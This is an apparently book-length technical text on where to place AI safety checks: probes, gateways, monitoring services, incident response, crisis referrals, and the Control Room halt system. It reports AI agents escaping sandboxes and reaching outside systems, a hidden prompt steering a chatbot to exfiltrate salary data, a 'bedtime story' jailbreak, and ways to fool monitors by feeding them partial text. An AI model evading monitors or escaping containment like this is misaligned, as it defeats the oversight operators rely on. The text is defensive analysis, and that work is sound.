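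### Why Google's probes failed on long prompts

A first-stage probe has to combine many token scores into one verdict, which is hard when the prompt is very long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* evaluated probes that screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed before, between or after large amounts of ordinary code.

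The simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens. If 200 harmful tokens score +5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, barely above the −1 it would be without the attack. This probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.88%.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution, but then any one of 900,000 tokens can produce a misleadingly high score. One probe of this type flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers' preferred probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

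The new design fixed only part of the problem. The preferred probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to blend into a longer story or scenario.

Pairing the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. This error rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities might choose different thresholds. The probe cleared prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores, and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

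The study also reports that a pair can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Under the cost formula, escalating 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone, so the lower figure presumably comes from a setting that escalates fewer or shorter prompts. All of these tests covered only prompts, not answers.

### Pausing the hypothetical answer

A cascade that judges answers can pause the text while the second stage decides. OpenAI does this in some higher-risk uses, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When an activation probe finds a suspicious pattern, the service stops streaming to the user and runs a separate check. If the check confirms the harm, the service blocks the answer. Otherwise, the stream resumes.

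Suppose a probe flags the hypothetical answer at its 20th harmful token and the second check takes two seconds. If the text keeps streaming at 80 tokens per second during the check, 20 + 80 × 2 = 180 harmful tokens get out. If the stream pauses, only about 20 get out, however long the check takes. Pausing also means that a harmless user whose answer is flagged by mistake waits two seconds. If the probe escalates 5.5% of answers, the average wait is 0.11 seconds per answer.

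A pause, like buffering at a gateway, is mild enough to justify on weaker suspicion. If the probe flagged the output at the fifth harmful token, only about five harmful tokens would get out.

OpenAI also screens by topic first. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, for instance, and a model called the safety reasoner then assesses whether the answer is dangerous. Someone seeking help with a pathogen can hardly avoid the topic, so the classifier should miss few dangerous requests, but it also escalates a lot of ordinary biology homework. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches, and that OpenAI sometimes runs it asynchronously to keep its products fast.

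### Sending rules to the local detector

A remote service can also send rules to the local side, such as a blocklist, a new threshold or a rewritten policy. A gateway or inference engine then enforces them without contacting the service about each request. This avoids the network delay, and users' text can stay on the operator's machines.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a detector that anyone can download, suits this arrangement because it takes a written policy as input along with the text it judges. A hospital could run it on its own servers, receive only the policy from outside, and adopt a new policy without retraining the model. Claude Code's administrators can similarly set rules for a whole company, including "hard deny" rules that apply even when an employee asks for the action. Garner Health used these central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

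Users can bypass central rules by writing local exceptions. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

Rules can also become outdated. Suppose a service adds a newly discovered attack to its blocklist, and gateways fetch the list every ten minutes. The average gateway stays exposed for another five minutes. A gateway that has lost its connection might enforce an old list for days while everything appears normal. If each list carried a version number and an expiry date, the operator could at least notice that a gateway's list was out of date.

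A stale threshold is harder to spot. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation probes separately for each model, so each model has to ship with its own threshold. In the worst case that Shire and Kim found, a model update multiplied a probe's false alarms by fifteen, which in a cascade would flood the second stage. The opposite error, in which the first stage clears harmful text that it used to escalate, is more dangerous because lower costs and faster answers make it look like an improvement. To control costs, *Smart Model Routing* recommends tracking the share of traffic that the first stage clears. The same number could serve as a safety alarm, and someone should investigate if the escalated share drops from 5.5% to 2% overnight.

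A faulty update can reach every server within minutes. If someone adds the word "kill" to a blocklist to stop threats, every gateway will soon block programmers who ask how to kill a process. Users will complain about a rule that is too strict, but an attacker may be the first to notice a misspelled rule that blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound. An update that crashes the detector can also cause an outage.

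A gradual rollout like Uber's limits the damage a bad update can do. But if an update against a known attack runs on only 1% of servers for the first hour, the other 99% stay open to the attack during that time. A short trial makes sense for a narrow, urgent rule, such as one that matches a single attack phrase, but a new threshold affects all traffic and should usually get a longer trial.

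## Acting through accounts, security teams and other outside resources

Stopping one harmful answer does not remove its causes. The user still has an account and can reword the question, an agent still has its passwords, and a faulty system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) will affect the next answer. External responders can deal with these causes, although they usually act after the answer is complete.

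### Remedies beyond a single answer

Suspending an account stops all later requests from it. This helps most when the evidence is spread over many requests. A question about how a company's login page works or how antivirus programs recognize malware is harmless on its own. Someone who asks both and then forty more like them may be planning a break-in, but a filter that judges one answer at a time would miss the pattern.

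After releasing a model, OpenAI looks for users who misuse it, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, reports that AI agents and human reviewers search together for people who misuse the models for hacking, biological weapons or distillation. The agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps when an attacker uses a different account for each part of a plan.

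A wrongful suspension harms the user much more than a wrongly blocked answer does. She may lose her saved work, and if her employer shares one account among 200 people, they all lose access. Two milder measures use the user's history but leave the account open. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarizes an OpenAI announcement that ChatGPT will share potentially dangerous information more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence.

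Blocking a network address is a cruder remedy, because an attacker can get a new address within seconds through a VPN, a service that relays traffic through another computer, while innocent people who share the old address stay blocked. Network blocks work better on traffic leaving the model's own servers, because the operator controls that network. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers of its network.

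An operator can also isolate a whole deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps before restoring limited access. Isolating a deployment affects every user, harmless or not. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, everyone lost access for nearly three weeks.

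Some harm happens on other people's computers. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping the model would not by itself undo the break-in, and the victim has to know about it to check its systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that developers should be required to notify affected organizations promptly in such cases.

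### From alert to action

Before any of this happens, people or automated systems must triage the alert (decide whether it is real and how urgent it is), choose a remedy, and send the command to an enforcement point.

Microsoft automates much of this for Copilot Studio agents. Cohen (2025), in *Protect Copilot Studio AI Agents in Real Time with Microsoft Defender*, describes a hidden prompt that makes a personnel chatbot try to send out salary data. Defender blocks the tool call and raises an alert. It then looks for related signals in the company's email, devices, user accounts and cloud services, and groups them into one incident. If an attacker sent the same hidden prompt to 40 employees, an analyst should ideally see one incident with 40 parts instead of 40 alerts. Defender also gathers evidence, works out how far the attack has spread, and recommends or carries out a remedy. For some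 kinds of attack, such as ransomware, it can contain the threat while analysts are still reviewing it.

Cohen argues that most single alerts need no immediate response because Defender has already stopped the unsafe action. That reasoning makes sense for a blocked tool call, but it wouldn't apply to an alert from an asynchronous detector that only observes. A security team that receives both kinds of alert in one queue needs a way to tell them apart.

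OpenAI uses a similar chain for its own models during training and testing. According to SecurityWeek, activation probes check every token, and automated investigators examine anything unusual for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to get around safeguards. High-priority alerts page the security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is useful because it avoids a long discussion when a case is unclear. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, far more than a probe alone would use.

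| Step | Microsoft Defender with Copilot Studio | OpenAI's research jobs | ChatGPT accounts flagged for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Triage | Automated grouping and investigation, with analysts | Automated investigators, then staff | Human reviewers |
| First action | Automated block of the tool call | Automated or staff-ordered pause | Suspension after human review |
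| Further action | Automated for some attacks, otherwise analysts | Staff investigate and repair | People decide whether to tell the police |

People can easily become the bottleneck in this chain, as they can when a gateway holds conversations for review. If 5,000 alerts arrive each day and analysts can handle 1,000, the queue grows by 4,000 a day. Grouping alerts helps if a few persistent attackers cause most of them, but much less if 5,000 different people each cause one.

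### Containing an incident in the first hour

Some alerts point to a failure that affects many users. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that a gap in a safety classifier can let out thousands of harmful answers before a reviewer sees the first. If one got out every second, that would be 3,600 an hour. Microsoft therefore recommends repairing such failures in three stages:

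| Stage | When | What responders do |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | First hour | Block inputs known to cause harm, turn on content filters, restrict access |
| Expand | First 24 hours | Use automated pattern analysis to find and block related variants |
| Fix at source | Following days or weeks | Update the classifier, adjust the model or change the wider system |

Suppose users discover that asking for a poison recipe "as a bedtime story" gets past the classifier. In the first hour, the team could block that phrase. By the next day, it could also block requests for the recipe as a poem or film script, or in other languages. Retraining the classifier to recognize the recipe in any form would take longer. The phrase also appears in requests for real bedtime stories, which is a reason to treat the blocklist as a temporary aid, as Microsoft does.

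Responders should be able to carry out at least one containment step within 60 minutes without knowing the cause. The 60 minutes start when the company declares an incident, so a team could meet the target even if harmful answers had gone out unnoticed for two days.

Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage. A programmer can usually confirm an ordinary bug fix by repeating the steps that caused the failure, but a language model may answer the same prompt safely nine times and harmfully the tenth. If a flaw shows up in 10% of attempts, a single test will miss it 90% of the time, and 20 tests in a row will all miss it about 12% of the time.

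Investigators need records of what the model wrote, but a private service is designed to keep as few as possible. Microsoft advises settling this conflict before an incident, with compromises on both sides. It also recommends rotating staff who handle harmful content and giving them breaks and support from colleagues. This leaves fewer people to handle alerts on any given day, but Microsoft considers these measures necessary for sound judgment during a long incident.

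### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for tracking research jobs, such as training runs and agent tests, and cutting off their models. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains how Control Room halts a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The halt is delayed because the engine uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, instead of looking up each one again. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero. The command comes from outside the serving environment but is enforced inside it by the inference engine, so the halt works even if a researcher's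 own program has no stop function.

Control Room covers research jobs, while OpenAI's public services have separate emergency procedures, but we can still apply Control Room's delay to the hypothetical answer. Suppose a monitor sends the halt order at 2.5 seconds, just as the text turns harmful. In the worst case, the halt takes effect 35 seconds later, at 37.5 seconds. The answer ended at 10 seconds, so all 600 harmful tokens have already reached the user. To keep any of them from the user, the halt would have to take effect within 7.5 seconds of the order.

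The halt can still prevent later outputs. If the user takes a minute to read the answer and type a follow-up question, the model won't answer it. Halting an agent could prevent more, because the first harmful step may be only one of hundreds.

The human part can take much longer, as it did in the September incident at OpenAI. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the agent's outside connection within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours after that. Saving 35 seconds would have made almost no difference to a process that took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. Under the 30-minute rule, the job should have stopped two hours earlier.

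The following table shows how many answers like the hypothetical one a single user could receive during each delay, if each began as soon as the last one ended:

| Delay | What it covers | Complete 10-second answers |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | Halt order to stop, at most | 3 |
| 30 minutes | OpenAI's limit for clearing a high-priority alert | 180 |
| 60 minutes | Microsoft's target for a first containment step | 360 |
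| 2 hours 48 minutes | OpenAI's September incident, first connection to stop | About 1,000 |

OpenAI could shorten the human part of the response by letting the monitor stop more jobs by itself. When a model reaches the internet, the system now pages the security team and stops the job automatically. This is a good case for automation because a training job that is supposed to run offline has no legitimate reason to be online. A wrongful stop wastes some computing time, but the researchers can restart the job. Automatically suspending a customer's account on equally strong suspicion would be harder to justify.

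### Rolling back Grok

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of a model or its instructions. An operator can often restore an old system prompt within minutes because it is only text. Restoring an old model takes more work because the operator has to load the old weights onto its servers and restore the probes and thresholds that belong to them.

xAI had to undo a bad update to its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies in public to users who tag it. On July 8, some of its replies praised Hitler, and in others it called itself "MechaHitler". In a public apology on July 12, xAI explained that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought outdated instructions back into use. They told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When the post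 was extremist, Grok's reply often was too.

The update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and switched them off that afternoon, about three or more hours later. The company also deleted offensive posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. It then removed the outdated code and rebuilt the surrounding system.

A filter on each reply might have caught the crudest posts, but Grok would have kept producing new ones under the same instructions, including some subtle enough to get through. Removing the instructions dealt with all of them at once. xAI said it ran experiments to find which sentences in the instructions were responsible. Microsoft's approach would be to switch off the replies before experimenting. This seems clearly right for a bot that posts in public, since a few hours without Grok's replies would have been a small loss.

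### Referring a user to a crisis service

When a user writes about suicide, the chatbot can explain how to reach someone trained to help. Blocking the answer may be the wrong remedy, because a person who says she wants to die and gets an error message is worse off than before.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give users who express suicidal thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. Companion chatbots are systems that give humanlike answers and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service. An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol that includes this notice and is designed to prevent the bot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The operator must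 publish details of the protocol on its website.

The law does not require the company to call the hotline, the police or a relative, so software can detect the message and show the notice within seconds, without anyone at the company reading the conversation. A false alarm does little harm, since a novelist writing a scene about suicide can ignore the phone number and keep working. But the notice helps only if the user acts on it.

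From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued, without including personal information. The count will be hard to interpret because missed crises lower it and false alarms raise it, such as when a chatbot shows the notice to a student who says homework is "killing" them.

OpenAI has extended the idea to other situations. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) promised that the company would direct users in distress to local helplines when ChatGPT has their location. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help.

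### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in British Columbia for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities". Human reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI shut the account down but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

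On February 10, 2026, the same person carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The Standard reports that it killed eight people and injured 27. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, at least seven months after the suspension.

O'Leary writes that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time before referring a case to the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's article that relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leadership decided against it. British Columbia makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026. Weichel (2026),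 in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court has tested the province's claims.

The suspension didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it missed a second account, which the company discovered only after police released the shooter's name. Reviewers knew about the first account, but once they closed it, they couldn't see what the shooter was doing on ChatGPT, so a suspension can leave a company knowing less about a user.

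OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for police referrals. A case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult decisions. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of its automated thresholds.

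O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter of February 26, so part of the change may have come before the attack. But looser criteria help with past cases only if someone reviews them again, and O'Leary mentions no review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Rechecking them as a precaution would have taken fairly little work, since the automated system and the reviewers had already narrowed a huge number of users to a short list.

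### When to tell the police

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. That is hard to know, because the police would have received the report more than six months before the attack, and what they could have done depends on what the messages said and what else the police knew. The public may soon be able to judge the messages for itself. The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on December 5 that a California judge had ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT.

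Reporting more cases would let the police compare what a user typed with facts they can find out, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a neighbor. A message that looks ambiguous on its own may look urgent next to those facts. No filter on ChatGPT's answers can make that comparison, and someone who already has a weapon and a plan may not need any more answers to carry it out. This argument for reporting doesn't depend on the claim that a call would have worked.

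But many people write about violence and will never hurt anyone. If 100 out of 100 million users are planning an attack, a process that reports 90 of them and wrongly reports only one in 10,000 of the others would give the police 90 correct reports and about 10,000 wrong ones. Each wrong report could send armed officers to the home of a crime writer or a teenager who made a bad joke. Such a visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. The police would also have to find the 90 real cases among the wrong reports, which could delay their response to real threats.

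OpenAI's actual process seems much more selective. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. O'Leary mentions "hundreds of millions of users", which would mean about one referral per million users, or fewer. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the new criteria made.

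Users lose some privacy even when the company reports no one. To catch banned users who return, the company has to keep their identifying details and check every new account against them. Human reviewers also read the conversations of people who turn out to be harmless. If users come to expect this, some who are troubled by violent thoughts may stop mentioning them, and then the chatbot can't refer them to help.

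These drawbacks justify different thresholds for different remedies. Software alone can trigger a helpline notice on a weak signal. Suspension should require stronger evidence and a way to appeal, and a police report should normally require a trained person to read the conversation in context. Reviewers shouldn't have to find a complete plan before reporting, though, because few people would tell a chatbot the date, place and weapon. OpenAI's old threshold seems to have been too strict in this respect, but the new one could produce too many wrong reports.

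OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Readers would need to know how many flagged accounts people reviewed, how long each referral took, and how often the police found a real danger, because a count of referrals alone would not be enough to judge the new threshold.

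## Who can see, change and verify the safeguard

The designs above work only if the safeguard is running as intended. The people who control the computer a detector runs on may be able to read users' text, change the rules or switch the detector off, and users usually can't tell whether it ran. An operator choosing between a local and an external safeguard therefore has to consider who would have these powers, as well as how fast each design acts.

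### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had to assume that some of them would write programs to reach files they weren't cleared to see. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

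1. It always runs.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Any program that skips the checks becomes part of the security system, so it must be tamper-proof and verifiable too. Suppose a company exempts its engineers' test accounts from its harm filter. An attacker who steals one of these accounts bypasses the filter, so the company has to guard the accounts as carefully as the filter.

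*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes a version of the first condition among its design principles. This principle, "complete mediation", requires the system to check every access to every object. Bartoli's course page, *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, calls it the core of access control today. OpenAI's Control Room falls short of this standard because its cached permissions leave a gap of up to 35 seconds.

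Anderson used the conditions to show why a Honeywell computer of the time wasn't secure. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system couldn't serve as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

Modern detectors are far larger. Uber's has about 30 billion parameters, and nobody can analyze how it will respond to every possible text. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights, but its score depends on the internal states of a huge model. Detectors of this kind therefore cannot meet the third condition. The enforcement point still might, since a program that releases text only after receiving an "allow" verdict can be short enough to check line by line. An operator could then verify that the system carries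 out every verdict, though some verdicts would still be wrong.

Anderson warned that hired attackers can reveal flaws in a system, but that their failure to find any doesn't show it is secure. The same limit applies to the 1,736 hours that testers spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers.

### How each placement does

None of the placements meets all three conditions:

| Placement | When it runs | Who could tamper with it | Can people verify it completely? |
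|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the inference engine | On the tokens it is set to read, unless it drops readings | Anyone who controls the model server | No, because its scores depend on the model |
| Gateway | On traffic that passes through it | Anyone who controls the gateway | Only if it uses simple rules |
| Monitoring service | When the serving side calls it | The service's staff, or an intruder there | Rarely, and customers may not see the code |
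| External responder | After an alert | The responder's staff, or an intruder there | No, because people make many of the decisions |

A gateway can leave requests unchecked even when all traffic passes through it. LiteLLM's settings for HiddenLayer's detector let a company run the detector on every request by default, but the application that is supposed to be checked can opt out.

The placements differ most when an intruder takes over the model server. The intruder can delete a local probe, or leave it running and ignore its scores. An external monitoring service keeps running and its records survive, but the intruder controls what the service receives. For the hypothetical 800-token answer, the server could send the service only the first 200 tokens, which are harmless, and send the user all 800. The service would return "allow", and its records would show a short, harmless answer. The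 server could also send the service the whole answer and ignore the "block" verdict.

As a defense, the service could sign each piece of text it approves. The user's application would then reject any text without a valid signature, and the compromised server couldn't produce one for the 600 harmful tokens. This works for a company that wants to protect its own staff or customers, but a user who wants the harmful text can switch to an application that ignores signatures.

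Another defense is to run the gateway on a separate machine, with different administrators, and make it the only route out of the model server. An intruder on the server then can't send text around the gateway, although they could still try to disguise the text.

### Who reads the text

An outside detector usually needs access to the content it evaluates. Microsoft warns Copilot Studio customers that an outside provider may have different data policies from Microsoft's and may process and store data outside the customer's region. The customer is responsible for ensuring that the provider's terms meet the applicable standards and regulations.

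Suppose a hospital in Lyon has an agent that looks up a patient's blood test and emails the results to her doctor. Before the email goes out, the monitoring service receives the results, because they are the output of an earlier tool call, along with the identity of the nurse using the agent. If the service runs in another country, the results leave France even though everyone involved is in Lyon. The service has to check harmless calls as well as harmful ones, so if one call in 1,000 is malicious, the other 999 expose data without preventing any harm.

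The hospital could avoid this by running the monitor on its own machines. With LiteLLM and HiddenLayer, this means installing HiddenLayer's software and changing the address the gateway sends text to. The hospital should also block the monitor's outgoing connections. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it.

With self-hosting, the same administrators may control both the model and its monitor, so one stolen password could let an attacker disable both. The hospital could give the monitor to a separate team, but a small company may not have one. Self-hosting also gives up much of what a shared service learns from its other customers.

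Another option is to remove sensitive details before sending the text to the external service. LiteLLM, however, redacts text only after HiddenLayer returns its verdict, so HiddenLayer has already received any card number that the redaction hides from the model. To hide the number from HiddenLayer as well, the gateway needs a local filter that runs before the HiddenLayer check.

Such a filter can also remove the evidence of an attack. In Microsoft's blind-copy example, a local filter that replaced both addresses with "[email]" would hide the attack by making the hacker's address look the same as the customer's. It would work better to replace each address consistently with its own label, such as "address A" for the customer and "address B" for the hacker. The monitor could then still detect that the lookup returned A and that the agent is about to write to B as well. But the monitor couldn't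 tell whether B belongs to the company, which may matter in less obvious cases.

The serving side could also send features, which are numbers computed from the text, such as the internal states that an activation probe reads. This would take a lot of bandwidth. The Iris probe reads 5,120 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number, the 800-token answer would take about 8 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes as text. The probe condenses each token's numbers to 64, and sending only those would take about 100 kilobytes.

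Features may not be private, because a detector can use them only if they carry information about what the text means. The 64 condensed numbers should reveal less than the full 5,120, since the probe learned to keep what helps it recognize hacking, but this isn't guaranteed, so they would still need testing for leaks. The service would also need a detector built for that model, and it couldn't easily verify that the numbers came from the text the user received. I expect a self-hosted monitor would be simpler for most companies.

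### Who can switch it off

In Copilot Studio, an administrator can disconnect the outside monitor at any time by clearing a checkbox. The checkbox controls whether Copilot Studio may share data with the monitor's provider, so clearing it because of a privacy complaint also turns off the provider's protection. Microsoft's built-in defenses against hidden instructions stay on.

An attacker who steals an administrator's account could clear the same checkbox. A company can make this harder to hide by having every change trigger an alert to someone who can't edit the setting. It could also require two people to approve each change, which would be a nuisance during an outage but would stop a single stolen account from removing the monitor.

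Users who download a model can see, change and verify its safeguards themselves. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the company's gateway or monitoring service. If the download comes with a probe, the user can delete the probe. For example, Undercurrent loads its probes from a configuration file, so a user can remove one by deleting its entry. The publisher has no user account to suspend and can't recall the downloaded copies.

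The model keeps the refusals its publisher trained into it, but fine-tuning can weaken them. The publisher can therefore best prevent misuse before release, when it can still change the training or keep the weights private. Local checks are still useful for people who want them. A school that runs a downloaded model has good reason to filter its answers and no reason to remove the filter, but that filter doesn't stop someone else from using their own copy to write malware.

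Users can also remove the check from models on phones and laptops, though this may take more skill. A phone maker could encrypt the model and let only an unmodified app unlock it, using the protected hardware that many phones already have for fingerprints and passwords. Most users would never get past this, but if one person extracted the weights and posted them online, everyone else could use them without repeating the work. When a phone passes difficult requests to a larger model on a server, the server should run its own check, because a modified app can report that any request is safe.

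### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer may worry about how a supplier will use its control over safeguards. This became a legal dispute in 2026. Anthropic's contracts for national security work prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in his department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

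Under Secretary Emil Michael gave several reasons in a memorandum. Anthropic had refused the contract term and could "alter system guardrails and model weights". One of its executives had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, which made Michael doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

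On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, read the law to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. It also didn't think the lack of a kill switch settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever.

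Judge Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" means something subversive and deceptive, because the law lists it alongside acts such as sabotage. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two sides had already argued much of this at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer presented trust as the main issue and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Katsas said the concern about an unpredictable model would remain even without a kill switch. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the model a "fundamental black box", and that Henderson called the designation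 "a spectacular overreach".

The federal court for the Northern District of California reached a different result on a separate designation under a narrower law. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that law, but held that they didn't control its own case. On free speech, the appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

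In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals case.

The majority is right on the technical point that a company that trains each new version can change what the model refuses to do, even if the customer runs every copy on its own servers. A customer can reduce this risk by testing each version before installing it and keeping the old one in reserve, though tests can't rule out every unwanted change and an old version gradually becomes less useful. But this risk, like the complaint that the model is a black box, applies to any company that keeps updating a model. The two sides disagree about the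 refused term and the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which set Anthropic apart from other such companies.

The same reasoning applies to outside monitoring services. A service that can block an agent's tool calls could start blocking all of them without waiting for a new version of the model. A customer worried about this could negotiate in advance who may change the rules, or keep the power to override the service's decisions. An override would protect the customer against the monitoring company, but it would also give an intruder another way to bypass the monitor.

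The exclusion remained in force in November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November 2026. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

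### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway that serves a whole company is an attractive target because all the traffic passes through it and it often holds the passwords and keys for every model the company uses. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site that Python programmers install software from. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

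LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a tool it used to scan its software for security problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a security advisory, also traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy. The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.

LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. It searched the computer for cloud and database passwords and other keys, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that version 1.82.8 also contained a second file, which triggered the theft as soon as the version was installed, while 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the infected part.

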